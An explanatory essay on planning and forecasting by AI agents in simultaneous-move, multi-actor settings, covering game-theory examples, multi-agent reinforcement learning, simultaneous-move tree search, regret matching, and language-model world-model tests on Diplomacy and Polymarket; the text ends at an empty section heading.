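# Planning and forecasting by AI agents when many actors move at once

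## What changes when everyone moves at once?

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses actions to pursue a goal. It often acts alongside others. A trading agent shares its market with other traders, a self-driving car shares a junction with other drivers, and a bidding agent faces rival bidders. An actor is any person, firm or agent whose choices affect the outcome. In a turn-based game such as chess, actors choose one after another and see the earlier choices, while in a simultaneous-move game they all choose before seeing one another's current choices. Game theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern founded in 1944, covers both cases and supplies most of the vocabulary below.

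### Two cars and a narrow bridge

Two cars reach a one-lane bridge from opposite ends. Suppose first that driver A is already driving onto the bridge when driver B arrives. B sees this, waits ten seconds and crosses. B doesn't have to guess what sort of person A is, because B can see what A has chosen to do.

Now suppose that both cars come round blind bends and reach the bridge at the same instant, so that each driver must go or wait without knowing what the other is about to do. If exactly one of them goes, things turn out as before. If both wait, they dither for 20 seconds. If both go, they meet in the middle, somebody has to reverse, and each loses 70 seconds. With these illustrative numbers, the seconds lost (A's first, then B's) are:

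| | B goes | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A goes | 70, 70 | 0, 10 |
| A waits | 10, 0 | 20, 20 |

The outcome of a round depends on the joint action, the full set of choices that all actors make in that round. In a table of two actors' choices, each cell is a joint action. A picks the row and B picks the column, so neither can pick the cell alone.

Let p be the probability that B goes. On average, A loses 70p seconds by going and 10p + 20(1 − p) seconds by waiting, and the two are equal at p = 1/4. If B is less likely than that to go, A should go; otherwise A should wait. A can't look up p and has to estimate it, and a bad estimate can lose A a lot of time. If A estimates p at 20% when it is really 50%, A goes and loses 35 seconds on average, instead of the 15 it would have lost by waiting.

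A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A best response is the action or policy that does best against given policies of the others. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per actor, in which no actor gains by changing its own policy alone. Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues (2019), in *OpenSpiel*, their guide to a software library of games and learning algorithms, turn this into something one can measure. For each actor i they compute

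δᵢ = (i's payoff from a best response to the others) − (i's payoff from its present policy).

At a Nash equilibrium, every δᵢ is zero. If both drivers always wait, each could save 20 seconds by going while the other waits, so each δᵢ is 20 seconds and their policies are not an equilibrium.

The bridge has three equilibria: A goes and B waits, B goes and A waits, or each driver goes with probability 1/4. The third treats the drivers alike, but each loses 17.5 seconds on average, and the cars meet in the middle one time in sixteen. Together the drivers lose 35 seconds, compared with ten when B could see A commit. The equilibria in which one driver waits are far better, but the table gives no basis for choosing between them. If A follows the first and B follows the second, both go and they meet in the middle.

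### Why a predictable player loses

The drivers at least want to avoid each other. When interests conflict outright, an actor has a further reason to worry about what others expect of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) illustrates this with matching pennies, a game in which two players show heads or tails at the same moment. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ.

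If the matching player always shows heads, the opponent soon learns to show tails and wins every round. If the matching player shows heads 60% of the time, the opponent still shows tails every time and wins 60% of rounds, which at a stake of one penny is an average gain of a fifth of a penny per round. Only an even split leaves the opponent nothing to exploit. The same reasoning applies to the opponent, so in the only Nash equilibrium each player shows heads half the time, at random. Choosing at random among actions with set probabilities is called a mixed strategy. Programs can approximate such mixtures with regret matching, which plays each action in proportion to how much better the program would have done so far by always playing that action.

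An opponent with a record of past rounds can exploit patterns in a player's moves. Software is especially exposed because, if an agent always responds to the same situation in the same way, anyone with a copy of it can run the copy to predict its next move.

Game theorists disagree about what a mixed strategy describes. Some think the player really does randomise, while others think the probabilities express the opponents' uncertainty about a choice the player makes for definite reasons. For an agent forecasting others, the difference matters less than it may seem, because a driver who has firm reasons for going still looks like a 25% risk to somebody who can't see those reasons.

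### Hidden choices, whatever the clock shows

Moves are effectively simultaneous when each player must choose without knowing the other's choice, even if they choose at different times. Lanctot and colleagues show this with rock, paper, scissors. One player writes a choice on a piece of paper and lays it face down, the other does the same, and then they turn both over. This is the same game as the usual one, because the second player doesn't know whether the first wrote rock, paper or scissors and needs one way of choosing for all three cases. If the first paper were face up, the second player could win every round.

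Any simultaneous-move game is thus equivalent to a turn-based game in which earlier choices stay hidden, so the later mover can't react to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives a business example: one firm may commit to a marketing campaign months before its competitor does, but if neither knows the other's plans when it decides, they are playing a simultaneous-move game. Similarly, if fog covers the bridge, B can arrive five seconds after A has set off and still face the harder version of the problem.

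Who is worse off when choices are hidden depends on the game. At the bridge, both drivers are worse off on average if they play the mixed equilibrium. In matching pennies, hidden choices help whoever chooses first. In the prisoner's dilemma, they make no difference. Two suspects each get two years if both stay silent and five if both confess, while a lone confessor goes free and the silent partner gets ten. Confessing shortens a suspect's own sentence whatever the partner does, so a suspect who wants the shortest sentence confesses whether or not the partner's choice is visible. Hidden choices cause problems when the best action depends on what the others do, as it does at the bridge.

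### Three difficulties that usually come together

When many actors move at once, an agent tends to face three difficulties together: it can't see the others' current choices, the number of possible joint actions is very large, and the other actors adapt to it. It helps to consider these difficulties separately, because a solution to one may not help with the others.

Even in matching pennies, which has only four joint actions and simple rules, neither player knows what the other will choose, because the choices are hidden. Philosophers call this strategic uncertainty. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) expresses the probability of an outcome, given the agent's own action, as a sum over every possible set of actions by the others. Each term multiplies the probability of that set by the probability of the outcome under the resulting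 joint action. An agent can know exactly how the world responds to each joint action and still forecast badly because it is wrong about what the others will do.

Choices multiply across actors, so ten drivers with two options each have 1,024 possible joint actions. In Diplomacy, a board game of armies and fleets, one player may command up to 17 units, with an average of 26 valid orders for each. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports that a single player often has more than 10²⁰ possible actions per turn, and a joint action combines the choices of every player on the board. That is too many to list, and random sampling can miss the few that matter. The paper describes a position in which France is doing well unless Austria chooses one of exactly two actions, either of which would drive out a crucial unit. A random draw from Austria's options finds one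 of the two about once in a million tries. This difficulty would remain even if Austria had to announce its orders first, because France would still have to plan ahead for what Austria might announce.

Adaptation is a separate problem from hidden information, since chess players adapt to each other with the whole board in view. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* contrasts kicking a rock down a hill with kicking a person down it. The rock's mass and the hill's slope don't depend on what the kicker intends, but the person will dodge or kick back.

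The same entry describes a river with three bridges. One is safe, falling rocks kill 10% of those who cross another, and cobras kill 20% on the third. An ordinary traveller takes the safe bridge. A fugitive whose armed pursuer has chosen one bridge to wait behind can't simply do the same, because she will expect it, and she can also work out any reason he might have for preferring another bridge. In equilibrium, the fugitive should take the safe bridge about 30% of the time, the rocky one 33% and the one with cobras 37%, and will survive about 60% of the time. The deadliest bridge gets the most use because the pursuer guards it least, which the fugitive couldn't work out by studying only the rocks and cobras.

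Adaptation also breaks the assumption in ordinary reinforcement learning, where an agent tries actions and learns from rewards, that the environment works the same way throughout training. An agent's rewards depend on everyone else's policies as well as its own, so, as Lanctot and colleagues put it, an agent "cannot maximize its return in isolation". If the others are learning too, the best response to their behavior last month may be a poor response now.

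### Rounds, markets and roads

In some settings, such as sealed-bid auctions and the game Diplomacy, actors move in strict rounds. Everyone commits, all choices are revealed, and the next round begins from a position that everyone can see. In markets and on roads, actors move at any moment, using information that is slightly out of date. A driver at 50 kilometres an hour covers about seven metres in half a second, so the gap in traffic that the driver is reacting to has already changed. The driver can see the other cars but not what their drivers have just decided.

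Ni and colleagues built tests for AI models from both kinds of setting, using Diplomacy and Polymarket, a market where people bet on future events by trading shares. A share priced at 0.70 implies a 70% chance that the event will happen. In Diplomacy, the current board and the full set of orders determine the next board exactly, but on Polymarket even a complete list of everyone's orders would leave the next price uncertain. Each trade goes through against offers already waiting in an order book, which the trade records leave out, and traders change their minds as news comes in. The same purchase can therefore move the price by different amounts on different days.

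When agents can act at any moment (asynchronously) instead of in strict rounds, each must also decide when to act. Waiting might bring better information, but in the meantime the price can change or a rival bidder can take the lead. Speed also starts to matter, because an agent that sees a change sooner can react while others are still using old information. When many similar agents read the same stale price, they can make correlated errors, all wrong in the same direction at the same time.

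Still, the two kinds of setting are similar. One can cut continuous time into short slices and treat the actions within each slice as one joint action, with "do nothing" as a permitted choice. Within a slice, actors can't see one another's choices, just as players writing secret orders can't. To that extent, the analysis of simultaneous games carries over, but someone has to choose the length of a slice, and one that suits a motorway would be far too long for high-speed trading.

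### The rules of Diplomacy

Much of the best evidence about AI in simultaneous games comes from Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players each run one of the great powers of Europe before the First World War. The map has 34 supply centres, and a player who controls 18 of them wins, though the survivors may also agree on a draw. Each power starts with three armies or fleets, except Russia, which has four, and its forces later grow or shrink with the number of centres it holds. A turn opens with negotiation, and Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023) allows players to say anything and makes none of it binding. Each player then secretly writes an order for every unit to hold, move, support another unit or, if it is a fleet, carry an army across water. Players reveal their orders at the same time and resolve them all together. Every unit has the same strength and a province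 holds only one, so two equal forces heading for the same empty province block each other and stay where they were. Gaining defended ground therefore takes support, which adds one unit's strength to another's. An army in Marseille can support an army moving from Paris to Burgundy, even another player's, but an attack on Marseille cancels the support. Apart from the initial draw for countries, luck plays no part. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes three versions of the game. Players exchange private messages in Press, make only public announcements in Public Press, and send no messages in No Press, where they can still signal through their orders.

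One example in the rulebook shows how a hidden choice can undo a plan. Russia has promised Germany that it will move the Russian army out of Prussia. Germany orders its army in Berlin into Prussia and its fleet in Kiel into Berlin. But Russia has lied, and orders its army to hold. The German army can't enter Prussia, so it stays in Berlin, and the fleet has to stay in Kiel. Both German orders were legal and would have worked if Russia had kept its word.

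### What agents mostly practise on

Little of the usual training of AI agents involves many actors moving at once. Plaat (2026) observes in *Learning to Play*, a textbook whose preface dates from 2020, that most books on reinforcement learning take the view of a single agent finding a path or planning a robot's movements. Chess and Go, the games in which AI has had its most famous successes, have two players who take turns and can both see the whole board. Exceptions include poker, which has hidden cards, and StarCraft, a war game in which both sides act continuously.

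Large language models, the text-producing systems that now drive many agents, have a similar gap, though they come from a different tradition. As chatbots they practise conversation, in which one user writes, waits for the answer and then replies. As agents they practise tasks for a single user, often in what Ni and colleagues call single-actor environments. Three common ones are ALFWorld (household chores described in text), WebShop (a simulated online shop) and StableToolBench (tasks that require other software). In all three, the agent is the only decision maker, and nothing changes until it acts. An agent can become very good at WebShop without ever encountering a case where another customer buys the last item while it compares prices.

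## Why do methods built for one actor, or for turns, break down?

Most programs that play games or plan ahead rely on learning, search or both. Reinforcement learning usually assumes a fixed environment, and search, which looks ahead from the current position, usually assumes that actors take turns. When several actors learn and move at once, both assumptions fail. How much this harms performance varies widely between games, and in some games simple methods do surprisingly well.

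### Learning while the others learn

Q-learning, a standard kind of reinforcement learning, keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth in each situation. The estimate is useful only if the action keeps having similar results. That condition fails at the one-lane bridge if each driver does whatever would have been best against the other's behavior last week. If both waited last week, each concludes that going would have meant no delay, so this week both go and lose 70 seconds. Each then concludes that waiting would have meant a delay of only ten seconds, so next week both wait, and the cycle starts again. Both drivers are right about the past, but the past is a poor guide because the other driver has changed too. Researchers call this the moving-target problem, or non-stationarity.

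*Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) describes a related problem in which a learner can't always tell chance events from another agent's experiments. If B normally waits but sometimes goes just to see what happens, A may conclude that going is risky, even though B will soon stop experimenting.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities in a policy directly. They estimate from experience which small change would raise the average reward (the gradient), make that change and repeat. Lowe and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, show how badly this can go as a group grows. Suppose N agents each choose 0 or 1, at first with equal probability, and get a reward only if all of them choose 1. They should all shift towards 1. But a single round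 reveals this only if all N happen to choose 1 in that round, so

P(the estimate from one round points the right way) = (1/2)ᴺ.

With two agents at even odds, both choose 1 in one round in four. With ten, all choose 1 in one round in 1,024, and with twenty, in about one in a million. In every other round the reward and the estimate are both zero, so the agents learn nothing but aren't misled. Averaging over many rounds helps, but the number of rounds needed doubles with each extra agent. Lowe and colleagues state the result for a game that rewards any unanimous choice, but their proof uses a version that rewards only unanimous 1s. In the game they state, the true gradient at even odds is zero, so there is no right direction for the estimate to point in.

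One remedy is to train each agent with a critic, a network that scores the agent's choices while taking the other agents' policies into account. The critic is needed only in training, and afterwards each agent acts on what it can observe. This approach is called centralized training with decentralized execution. Its drawback is that gradient estimates are noisier when a critic scores everyone's actions together than when each agent has its own critic, and *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2021) gives a theorem for how much noisier.

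### Independent learners often cope

Agents that ignore one another's learning often do well anyway. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues trained teams of StarCraft units to fight the game's built-in AI at its hardest setting. Each unit treated its teammates as part of the environment and learned with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a policy-gradient method that limits how far a policy can move in one update. On a hard map called corridor, the independent learners won 80% of test games, while MAPPO, a version with a centralized critic, won none. On two other hard maps, the independent learners won 60% and 90% of games, compared with 9% and 80% for MAPPO. The MAPPO figures come from an early report by another team, so the margins deserve some caution. The units were also not fully independent, because they shared one neural network.

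Without the limit on updates, the agents did poorly on all six maps where the researchers tested this, and learning more slowly didn't make up for it. A plausible explanation is that the limit stops each agent from changing too abruptly for the others to adapt. The researchers also suggest that coordination is easier in StarCraft because a battle lasts many steps, so a team can solve a hard coordination problem as a series of easier ones. In the game that Lowe and colleagues analyze, the agents get no reward unless they all act correctly in the same round.

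Plain methods hold up in games of pure conflict too. The standard worry is that self-play, which means training an agent against copies of itself, can go through the same strategies repeatedly. In rock, paper, scissors, a learner that settles on one action at a time will chase its copies from rock to paper to scissors and back, and an opponent who knows its current favorite wins every round. Researchers therefore built elaborate methods based on game theory. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) compared several of these with PPO and two similar plain methods in over 7,000 training runs. The runs covered five two-player games with hidden information, including tic-tac-toe in which neither player sees the other's marks. The elaborate methods did no better than the plain ones, measured by how much a worst-case opponent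 could win from each trained policy.

The plain methods needed careful tuning, with a stronger push towards random play than is usual for single-agent problems, which makes sense because a predictable player loses. Four of the five games were fairly alike. Players in them take turns and their moves are hidden, so the result applies to simultaneous play only because taking turns with hidden moves is equivalent to moving at the same time.

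*Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (Atif and Atif, 2026) tested truly simultaneous moves, with two predators chasing two prey around a small grid. Independent learners each kept a table of values for their own five actions, while central learners kept one table per team covering all 25 joint actions. After 200,000 practice games, the central learners did significantly worse in 46 of 48 comparisons, both as hunters and as prey. They had far more entries to fill in with the same experience, and predators didn't need to work together because one could make a catch alone. Central learning clearly helped only on the smaller grid with fast prey that never tired. There, having both predators follow the highest-valued joint action in their table cut the time to make two captures from 40.8 steps to 23.7. On the larger grid, the team had usually never tried the highest-valued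 joint action, and the advantage disappeared.

An agent can do well against the actors it trained with and still be easy for a new one to exploit. The independent hunters had this weakness, though their training scores didn't show it. When the researchers froze them on the smaller grid and trained new prey against them, the new prey outlasted the original prey by 11 to 47 steps in the settings without a stamina limit.

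Whether independent or central training works better seems to depend on what the game rewards. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), a benchmark with 16 training algorithms for games that mix cooperation and competition, finds that independent learners match or beat centrally trained ones in games that reward sustained reciprocity, while centrally trained learners do better where agents must coordinate or keep free-riders in check. The moving-target problem is therefore a good reason to distrust guarantees borrowed from single-agent learning, but it doesn't reliably predict which method will do better in a particular game.

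### What search gets wrong by taking turns

Learning happens mostly before an agent acts. Search happens on the spot, and here the trouble with simultaneous moves is easier to pin down. Take a game in which an agent and an opponent each choose Left or Right at the same moment. The numbers are the points that the agent wins from the opponent:

| | Opponent: Left | Opponent: Right |
|---|---|---|
| Agent: Left | 2 | −1 |
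| Agent: Right | −1 | 1 |

Suppose an agent and its opponent each choose Left or Right at the same time. The agent scores 2 if both choose Left, 1 if both choose Right, and −1 if their choices differ. A program built for chess has to assume that one player moves first and the other sees that move before replying. If the agent moves first, the opponent chooses the opposite, so the search values the game at −1. If the opponent moves first, the agent will match its choice, so the opponent chooses Right to keep the agent's score down, and the search values the game at 1.

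Both values are wrong. Suppose the agent plays Left with probability p. It gets 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 on average if the opponent plays Left, and −p + (1 − p) = 1 − 2p if the opponent plays Right. These are equal at p = 0.4, so by playing Left 40% of the time the agent gets 0.2 on average whatever the opponent does. The opponent can keep the agent's average from going above 0.2 by also playing Left 40% of the time.

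The errors matter when the game is one branch of a larger plan. Suppose the agent could take a certain 0.5 points instead of playing. A search that lets the agent reply values the game at 1, so it chooses to play. The game is actually worth 0.2, so the agent ends up 0.3 points worse off on average, even if it then plays perfectly. If the alternative is a certain loss of 0.5, a search that lets the opponent reply accepts the loss to avoid the same game. *Simultaneous AlphaZero* (Becker and Sunberg, 2025) makes the general point that a turn-based version is too optimistic for whoever moves last, because that player can react to a move it wouldn't really see.

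Turn-based search also produces poor strategies. If the search has the opponent move second, Left and Right both score −1, so the program picks one by a tie-breaking rule, and an opponent who knows the rule wins a point every time. If the search has the agent move second, the recommended plan is to match the opponent's choice, which the agent can't do when both move at once.

Treating moves as turns still gives the right answer in some simultaneous games. If the agent won 1 instead of losing 1 when it played Left against Right, Left would never be worse than Right. Both searches would then correctly value the game at 1, and Left would be a best move in both. The true value of a two-player zero-sum game always lies between the two turn-based answers, so when they agree, imposing an order on the moves does not change the value.

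### Why Monte Carlo tree search may not settle

Monte Carlo tree search is the look-ahead method in AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind program that mastered Go and chess. It plays many simulated games from the current position and builds a tree of the positions it reaches. At each position, it records how well each action has done and uses a selection rule to decide what to try next. After each simulation, it uses the result to update the records for every position along the path. An obvious way to handle simultaneous moves is to run two selection rules at each position, one for each player, and let the pair of chosen actions determine the next position.

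The most popular selection rule, UCB, adds a bonus to the average result of actions it has seldom tried, then picks the action with the highest total. *Convergence of Monte Carlo Tree Search in Simultaneous Move Games* (Lisý, Kovařík and colleagues, 2013) cites earlier work showing that UCB doesn't converge to a Nash equilibrium even in a simple one-round game. UCB is designed to find a single best action, but the Left–Right game doesn't have one. The two players can keep changing their preferred actions in response to each other, much as the drivers did at the bridge.

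A better rule should at least be Hannan consistent, which means that in the long run it does as well on average as the best single action would have done in hindsight. If both players in a one-round, two-player zero-sum game (where whatever one player wins, the other loses) use such rules, the averages of their choices converge to a Nash equilibrium. Kovařík and Lisý (2017), in *Analysis of Hannan Consistent Selection for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, prove that play in a longer game may not converge to an equilibrium even with a Hannan-consistent rule at every position. They construct a game with payoffs between 0 and 1, and a Hannan-consistent rule, for which standard search settles on strategies from which some player could gain more than 0.2 by switching.

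The failure comes from timing. Suppose a branch of the tree pays 0 and 1 on alternate visits, so it is worth 0.5 on average, and its next payoff stays the same until somebody visits it. If the player stays away for eight rounds while the next payoff is 0, visits in the ninth, and returns in the tenth to collect the 1, the branch appears in hindsight to have offered 0 in nine rounds out of ten. Always taking it therefore looks worth only 0.1, and the player has no regret about avoiding it. In the counterexample, the rules at different positions synchronize in a way that makes the best strategy look bad.

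Kovařík and Lisý fix this by updating each position with the average result from the branch below instead of the latest one. The average barely changes from one visit to the next, so timing no longer matters. They prove that with this change any Hannan-consistent rule that keeps trying every action will converge to an equilibrium, which extends a proof by Lisý and colleagues for an earlier averaged version. The counterexample makes the problem look worse than it is in practice. In Kovařík and Lisý's experiments, the standard search with regret matching generally got as close to equilibrium as the averaged one, and got there faster. However, the guarantees assume unlimited simulation, and an agent at a junction has time for only a little.

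### Solving each round as a small game

The program can avoid assuming that either player moves first by solving a small game at each position. It draws up a table like the one above, with a row for each of its own actions and a column for each of the opponent's. Each cell holds the immediate reward plus the estimated value of the position that follows. The program solves the game and enters its value in the table for the position one round earlier. The Left–Right game, for instance, would appear in an earlier table as 0.2. Working backwards gives a value and a mixed strategy for every position in the tree.

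Regret matching is a convenient way of solving the tables. For each action a, it keeps a running total R(a) of how much better that action would have done than the strategy actually played. If σₜ is the player's mixed strategy at iteration t, bₜ is what the opponent plays, and u is the payoff, then

Rₜ₊₁(a) = Rₜ(a) + u(a, bₜ) − u(σₜ, bₜ).

The next strategy plays each action in proportion to its positive regret:

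σₜ₊₁(a) = max(Rₜ₊₁(a), 0) ÷ the sum of max(Rₜ₊₁(a′), 0) over all actions a′.

If no action has positive regret, the player chooses among them evenly.

In the Left–Right game, both players start at 50–50. Against an even mixture, the agent earns 0.5 by playing Left, 0 by playing Right and 0.25 by playing its own mixture. Its regrets are +0.25 for Left and −0.25 for Right, so it switches entirely to Left. By the same calculation, the opponent switches entirely to Right. The agent then loses a point, whereas Right would have won one. Its total regrets become 0.25 for Left and 1.75 for Right, so its third strategy plays Left only 12.5% of the time.

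The strategies keep swinging, but their average over all iterations approaches 40% Left. According to Becker and Sunberg, the average regret after T iterations is at most Δ√n/√T, where Δ is the range of the payoffs and n is the number of actions. Here Δ is 3 and n is 2, so after 10,000 iterations the average regret is at most 0.042. In a two-player zero-sum game, neither player could then gain more than twice that bound, about 0.085, by switching from its average strategy.

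### Seven players and a weaker promise

A table of every joint action is easy to fill in for two players, but with seven players and only 15 candidate actions each, it has 15⁷ cells, or about 171 million. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses sampling instead of filling in the whole table. In each iteration, every player draws one action from its current strategy. The program then takes the players one at a time, holds the other six draws fixed, and checks how each of that player's 15 actions would have done. Each iteration therefore takes 7 × 15 = 105 evaluations.

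Regrets from a single draw are noisy, so the method needs many iterations. SearchBot, a Diplomacy program that Gray and colleagues built this way, runs up to 4,096 per turn. With 15 candidate actions per player, that would take about 430,000 evaluations, roughly 400 times fewer than filling in the table once. But the 15 candidates may not include the actions that matter. SearchBot relies on a model of human play to choose them, while its successor DORA learns without human games.

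Regret matching also loses its guarantee of reaching a Nash equilibrium when there are more than two players or their interests partly overlap, except in a few special cases. It is then guaranteed to reach only a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a probability distribution over joint actions under which no actor would do better on average by committing in advance to one fixed action while the others carry on as before. Unlike in a Nash equilibrium, the actors' choices may be linked, as when drivers respond to the same traffic light.

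Suppose that at the bridge, A goes and B waits half the time, and B goes and A waits the other half. Each driver loses five seconds on average and would lose more by deciding in advance always to go (35 seconds) or always to wait (15 seconds), so this is a good coarse correlated equilibrium. But if each driver's program computes this equilibrium alone and then randomizes only its own move, each goes with probability 1/2 independently of the other. The drivers then meet in the middle a quarter of the time and lose 25 seconds each on average. That is worse than the 17.5 seconds of the mixed Nash equilibrium, and either driver could save ten seconds by always waiting.

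In a two-player zero-sum game, an agent that plays its part of a Nash equilibrium is guaranteed at least the value of the game on average against any opponent. This guarantee doesn't hold at the bridge or in Diplomacy. Gray and colleagues acknowledge this, and they justify using regret matching in Diplomacy by how well it plays.

### Simultaneous AlphaZero

Becker and Sunberg keep to two-player zero-sum games and try to make simultaneous search fast enough for large problems with continuous positions, such as vehicles chasing each other. Their program, Simultaneous AlphaZero, runs regret matching at every node in the search tree. As in the original AlphaZero, a neural network learns from earlier searches to predict how good a state is, so the search can stop after a few rounds and use the prediction.

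The less familiar addition is a head start. The program also learns to predict the regrets and average strategies that a long search would produce, and starts regret matching from those instead of from zero. Suppose the predictions stand in for T₁ earlier iterations, each counted with weight w, and the program then runs T₂ new ones. Becker and Sunberg prove that a weighted average of the regret is at most

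Δ√n / √(wT₁ + T₂) + wT₁(2δᵤ + δᴿ) / (wT₁ + T₂),

where δᵤ is how far the payoffs have changed since the earlier search and δᴿ is the error in the predicted regrets. Trusting the predictions more (a larger w) shrinks the left-hand fraction but gives their errors more influence through the right-hand one. Both fractions vanish as T₂ grows, so bad predictions can delay a good answer but can't prevent one. The full proof covers a version that trains on positions drawn from a fixed distribution, whereas the program in the main experiments trains on positions from its own self-play.

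A small test measured the effect of the head start alone in a game of tag between two simulated cars. After 64 iterations of a five-round-deep search from scratch, the players could still gain an average total of 0.251 by switching strategies. Starting from accurate regrets and strategies cut this to 0.150. The head start still helped when these starting values had errors of 0.1, but with errors of 0.2 it gave a worse result than starting from scratch.

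Becker and Sunberg then played three versions of their search against one another: one with no learned guidance, one with learned position values only, and one with the head start as well. None of the three takes turns, so the matches measure the benefit of learned guidance but don't show how much a turn-based program would have lost. In the car game, where an attacker tries to reach a goal before a defender intercepts it, both guided versions beat the unguided one by about 0.60 points a game, averaged over the two roles. The head start added only about 0.05 points.

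It helped more in a harder game, in which one satellite tries to keep another in view while its target hides behind the Earth or in the Earth's shadow. Scores measure the quality of the observer's signal and averaged between about 7 and 15 across match-ups. The full program beat the unguided search by 2.8 points and the version with values alone by 0.7, each with a standard error of about 0.3. These gains required a very small weight, 0.025, on the predicted regrets. At larger weights, the search relied too heavily on rough predictions and played worse.

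## How well can an agent forecast what many others are about to do?

Search programs such as Simultaneous AlphaZero work out what an opponent would do in equilibrium. People and firms often do something else, so an agent among them needs to forecast what they will actually do. One source of forecasts is a world model, which predicts what will happen after a proposed action. *Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) points out that most existing world models treat other agents as part of the environment. Ni and colleagues tested language models as world models in Diplomacy and on Polymarket, where other people's choices decide much of the outcome. The models learned fairly well how each world responds to a known set of actions, but they were poor at predicting what those actions would be.

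### Two forecasts in one

In the formula that Ni and colleagues use, a forecast of the others' actions multiplies a forecast of the world's response, summed over everything the others might do:

P(outcome | record, own action) = Σ P(others' actions | record, own action) × P(outcome | record, everyone's actions).

In Diplomacy, the rules determine the outcome once every player's orders are known. Suppose Germany orders an army into Prussia and estimates an 80% chance that the Russian army there will leave. If nobody else interferes, the German army has an 80% chance of getting in. Germany can improve that forecast only by predicting Russia's move better, not by understanding the rules better.

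To measure the parts separately, the researchers gave each model the same positions in two forms, one with every player's orders and one with only the agent's own, and asked it to write out the next board. The positions came from 33,279 human games played without negotiation on the website webDiplomacy. The researchers replayed the games in a rules engine and kept the 99.7% that it reproduced exactly.

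Two small open models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, were fine-tuned (trained further) on 20,000 examples of the task. Two closed models, GPT-6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna, were prompted with instructions alone and ran at a low reasoning-effort setting. No model received a map or a list of legal orders.

### The same boards with the others' orders hidden

These are the percentages of predictions that got every unit and supply centre on the board right. Players' orders interact most in movement phases.

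| | All phases: everyone's orders given | All phases: own orders only | Movement phases: everyone's orders given | Movement phases: own orders only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 65.1 | 20.8 | 30.8 | 1.8 |
| GPT-6-Sol, prompted | 40.5 | 7.5 | 10.1 | 1.4 |
| Simple rule: every given order succeeds, all other units stay put | 51.1 | 7.7 | 4.8 | 1.9 |

Without seeing the other players' orders, Qwen3-8B predicted about two thirds fewer boards correctly, and GPT-6-Sol about four fifths fewer. In movement phases, no model beat the simple rule, which is equivalent to assuming that the other players do nothing.

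The rule's lead over Qwen3-8B is meaningless because both scored close to zero, with about 19 and 18 boards right out of 1,000. F1 is a more lenient score that gives credit for each unit whose owner, type and location are right. Over all phases, Qwen3-8B with only its own orders scored 84.3 on F1, and the simple rule scored 83.0. Copying the old board unchanged scored 81.5, because most units don't move far from one phase to the next. By either measure, Qwen3-8B did little or no better than assuming that nobody else would act.

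This result also holds with one opponent instead of six. On two-player games, Qwen3-8B got 53.0% of movement boards right when given both players' orders and 0.9% when given only one player's. Training only on seven-player games may have hurt it, but it still handled the smaller game well enough when it had all the orders.

### How small errors compound

Much of the collapse is arithmetic. The model of human play that Gray and colleagues built for SearchBot predicted about 62% of orders correctly. If errors were independent, it would get all three orders of a three-unit player right with probability

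0.62³ ≈ 0.24.

At the start of a game, an agent with three units faces 19 units that belong to other players. The chance of getting all of their orders right would be

0.62¹⁹ ≈ 0.00011,

or about once in 9,000 tries.

In practice, forecasting errors are correlated. A player who attacks Burgundy gives several related orders, and a forecaster that recognizes the attack may predict them all. On the other hand, single-order accuracy can overstate a forecaster's skill. DipNet, a program that Paquette and colleagues trained to copy human players, predicted 61.3% of orders correctly when it could see the same player's true orders for earlier units in the list, but only 47.5% when it had to rely on its own predictions for those units. It predicted a player's complete set of orders correctly 23.5% of the time.

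DipNet's results also show why the whole-board score should be interpreted carefully. Ni and colleagues used DipNet to predict the other players' orders, then let the rules engine work out the result. It got 45.9% of the orders right, compared with 30.7% for Qwen3-8B and 20.7% for GPT-6-Sol. Yet it got only 0.1% of movement boards completely right, which is worse than assuming that nobody else moves. A forecaster that predicts many moves has many chances to be wrong, while assuming no movement succeeds in the occasional phase when little happens.

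An agent seldom needs to predict every order on the board. Germany needs to know what one Russian army will do, and predicting single orders correctly 46% of the time might be useful for that. Each model also had to submit a single prediction of all the orders, so a model that gave the true orders a 40% chance could score the same as one that gave them no chance. The Diplomacy results are strong evidence that these models can't reliably predict the complete joint action, but weaker evidence about whether a model could give sensible odds on the few orders that matter.

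### Why the market looked easier

On Polymarket, the models had to predict whether a price would fall, stay the same or rise over the next hour. Qwen3-8B was right 65.5% of the time when it had every trader's orders and 60.2% when it had only the agent's own. With the same change, GPT-6-Sol's accuracy fell from 54.6% to 48.5%, while GPT-6-Luna's rose from 43.0% to 46.1%.

The smaller drop doesn't mean that traders are easier to predict than Diplomacy players, because three quarters of the test cases began with a large order from the agent itself. Such an order, worth at least a tenth of the previous day's trading, can move the price on its own. In those cases, knowing the other traders' orders raised the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B by only about one point, compared with about 22 points when the agent did nothing. The forecasts of an agent that seldom trades therefore depend much more on other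 traders' choices than the headline figures suggest.

The two tests also differ in how much accuracy the forecasts could lose. With the order book hidden, the market forecasts were unreliable even when the models had everyone's orders. Guessing one of three directions is also far easier than reproducing a board with dozens of units.

### More data, bigger models and longer histories

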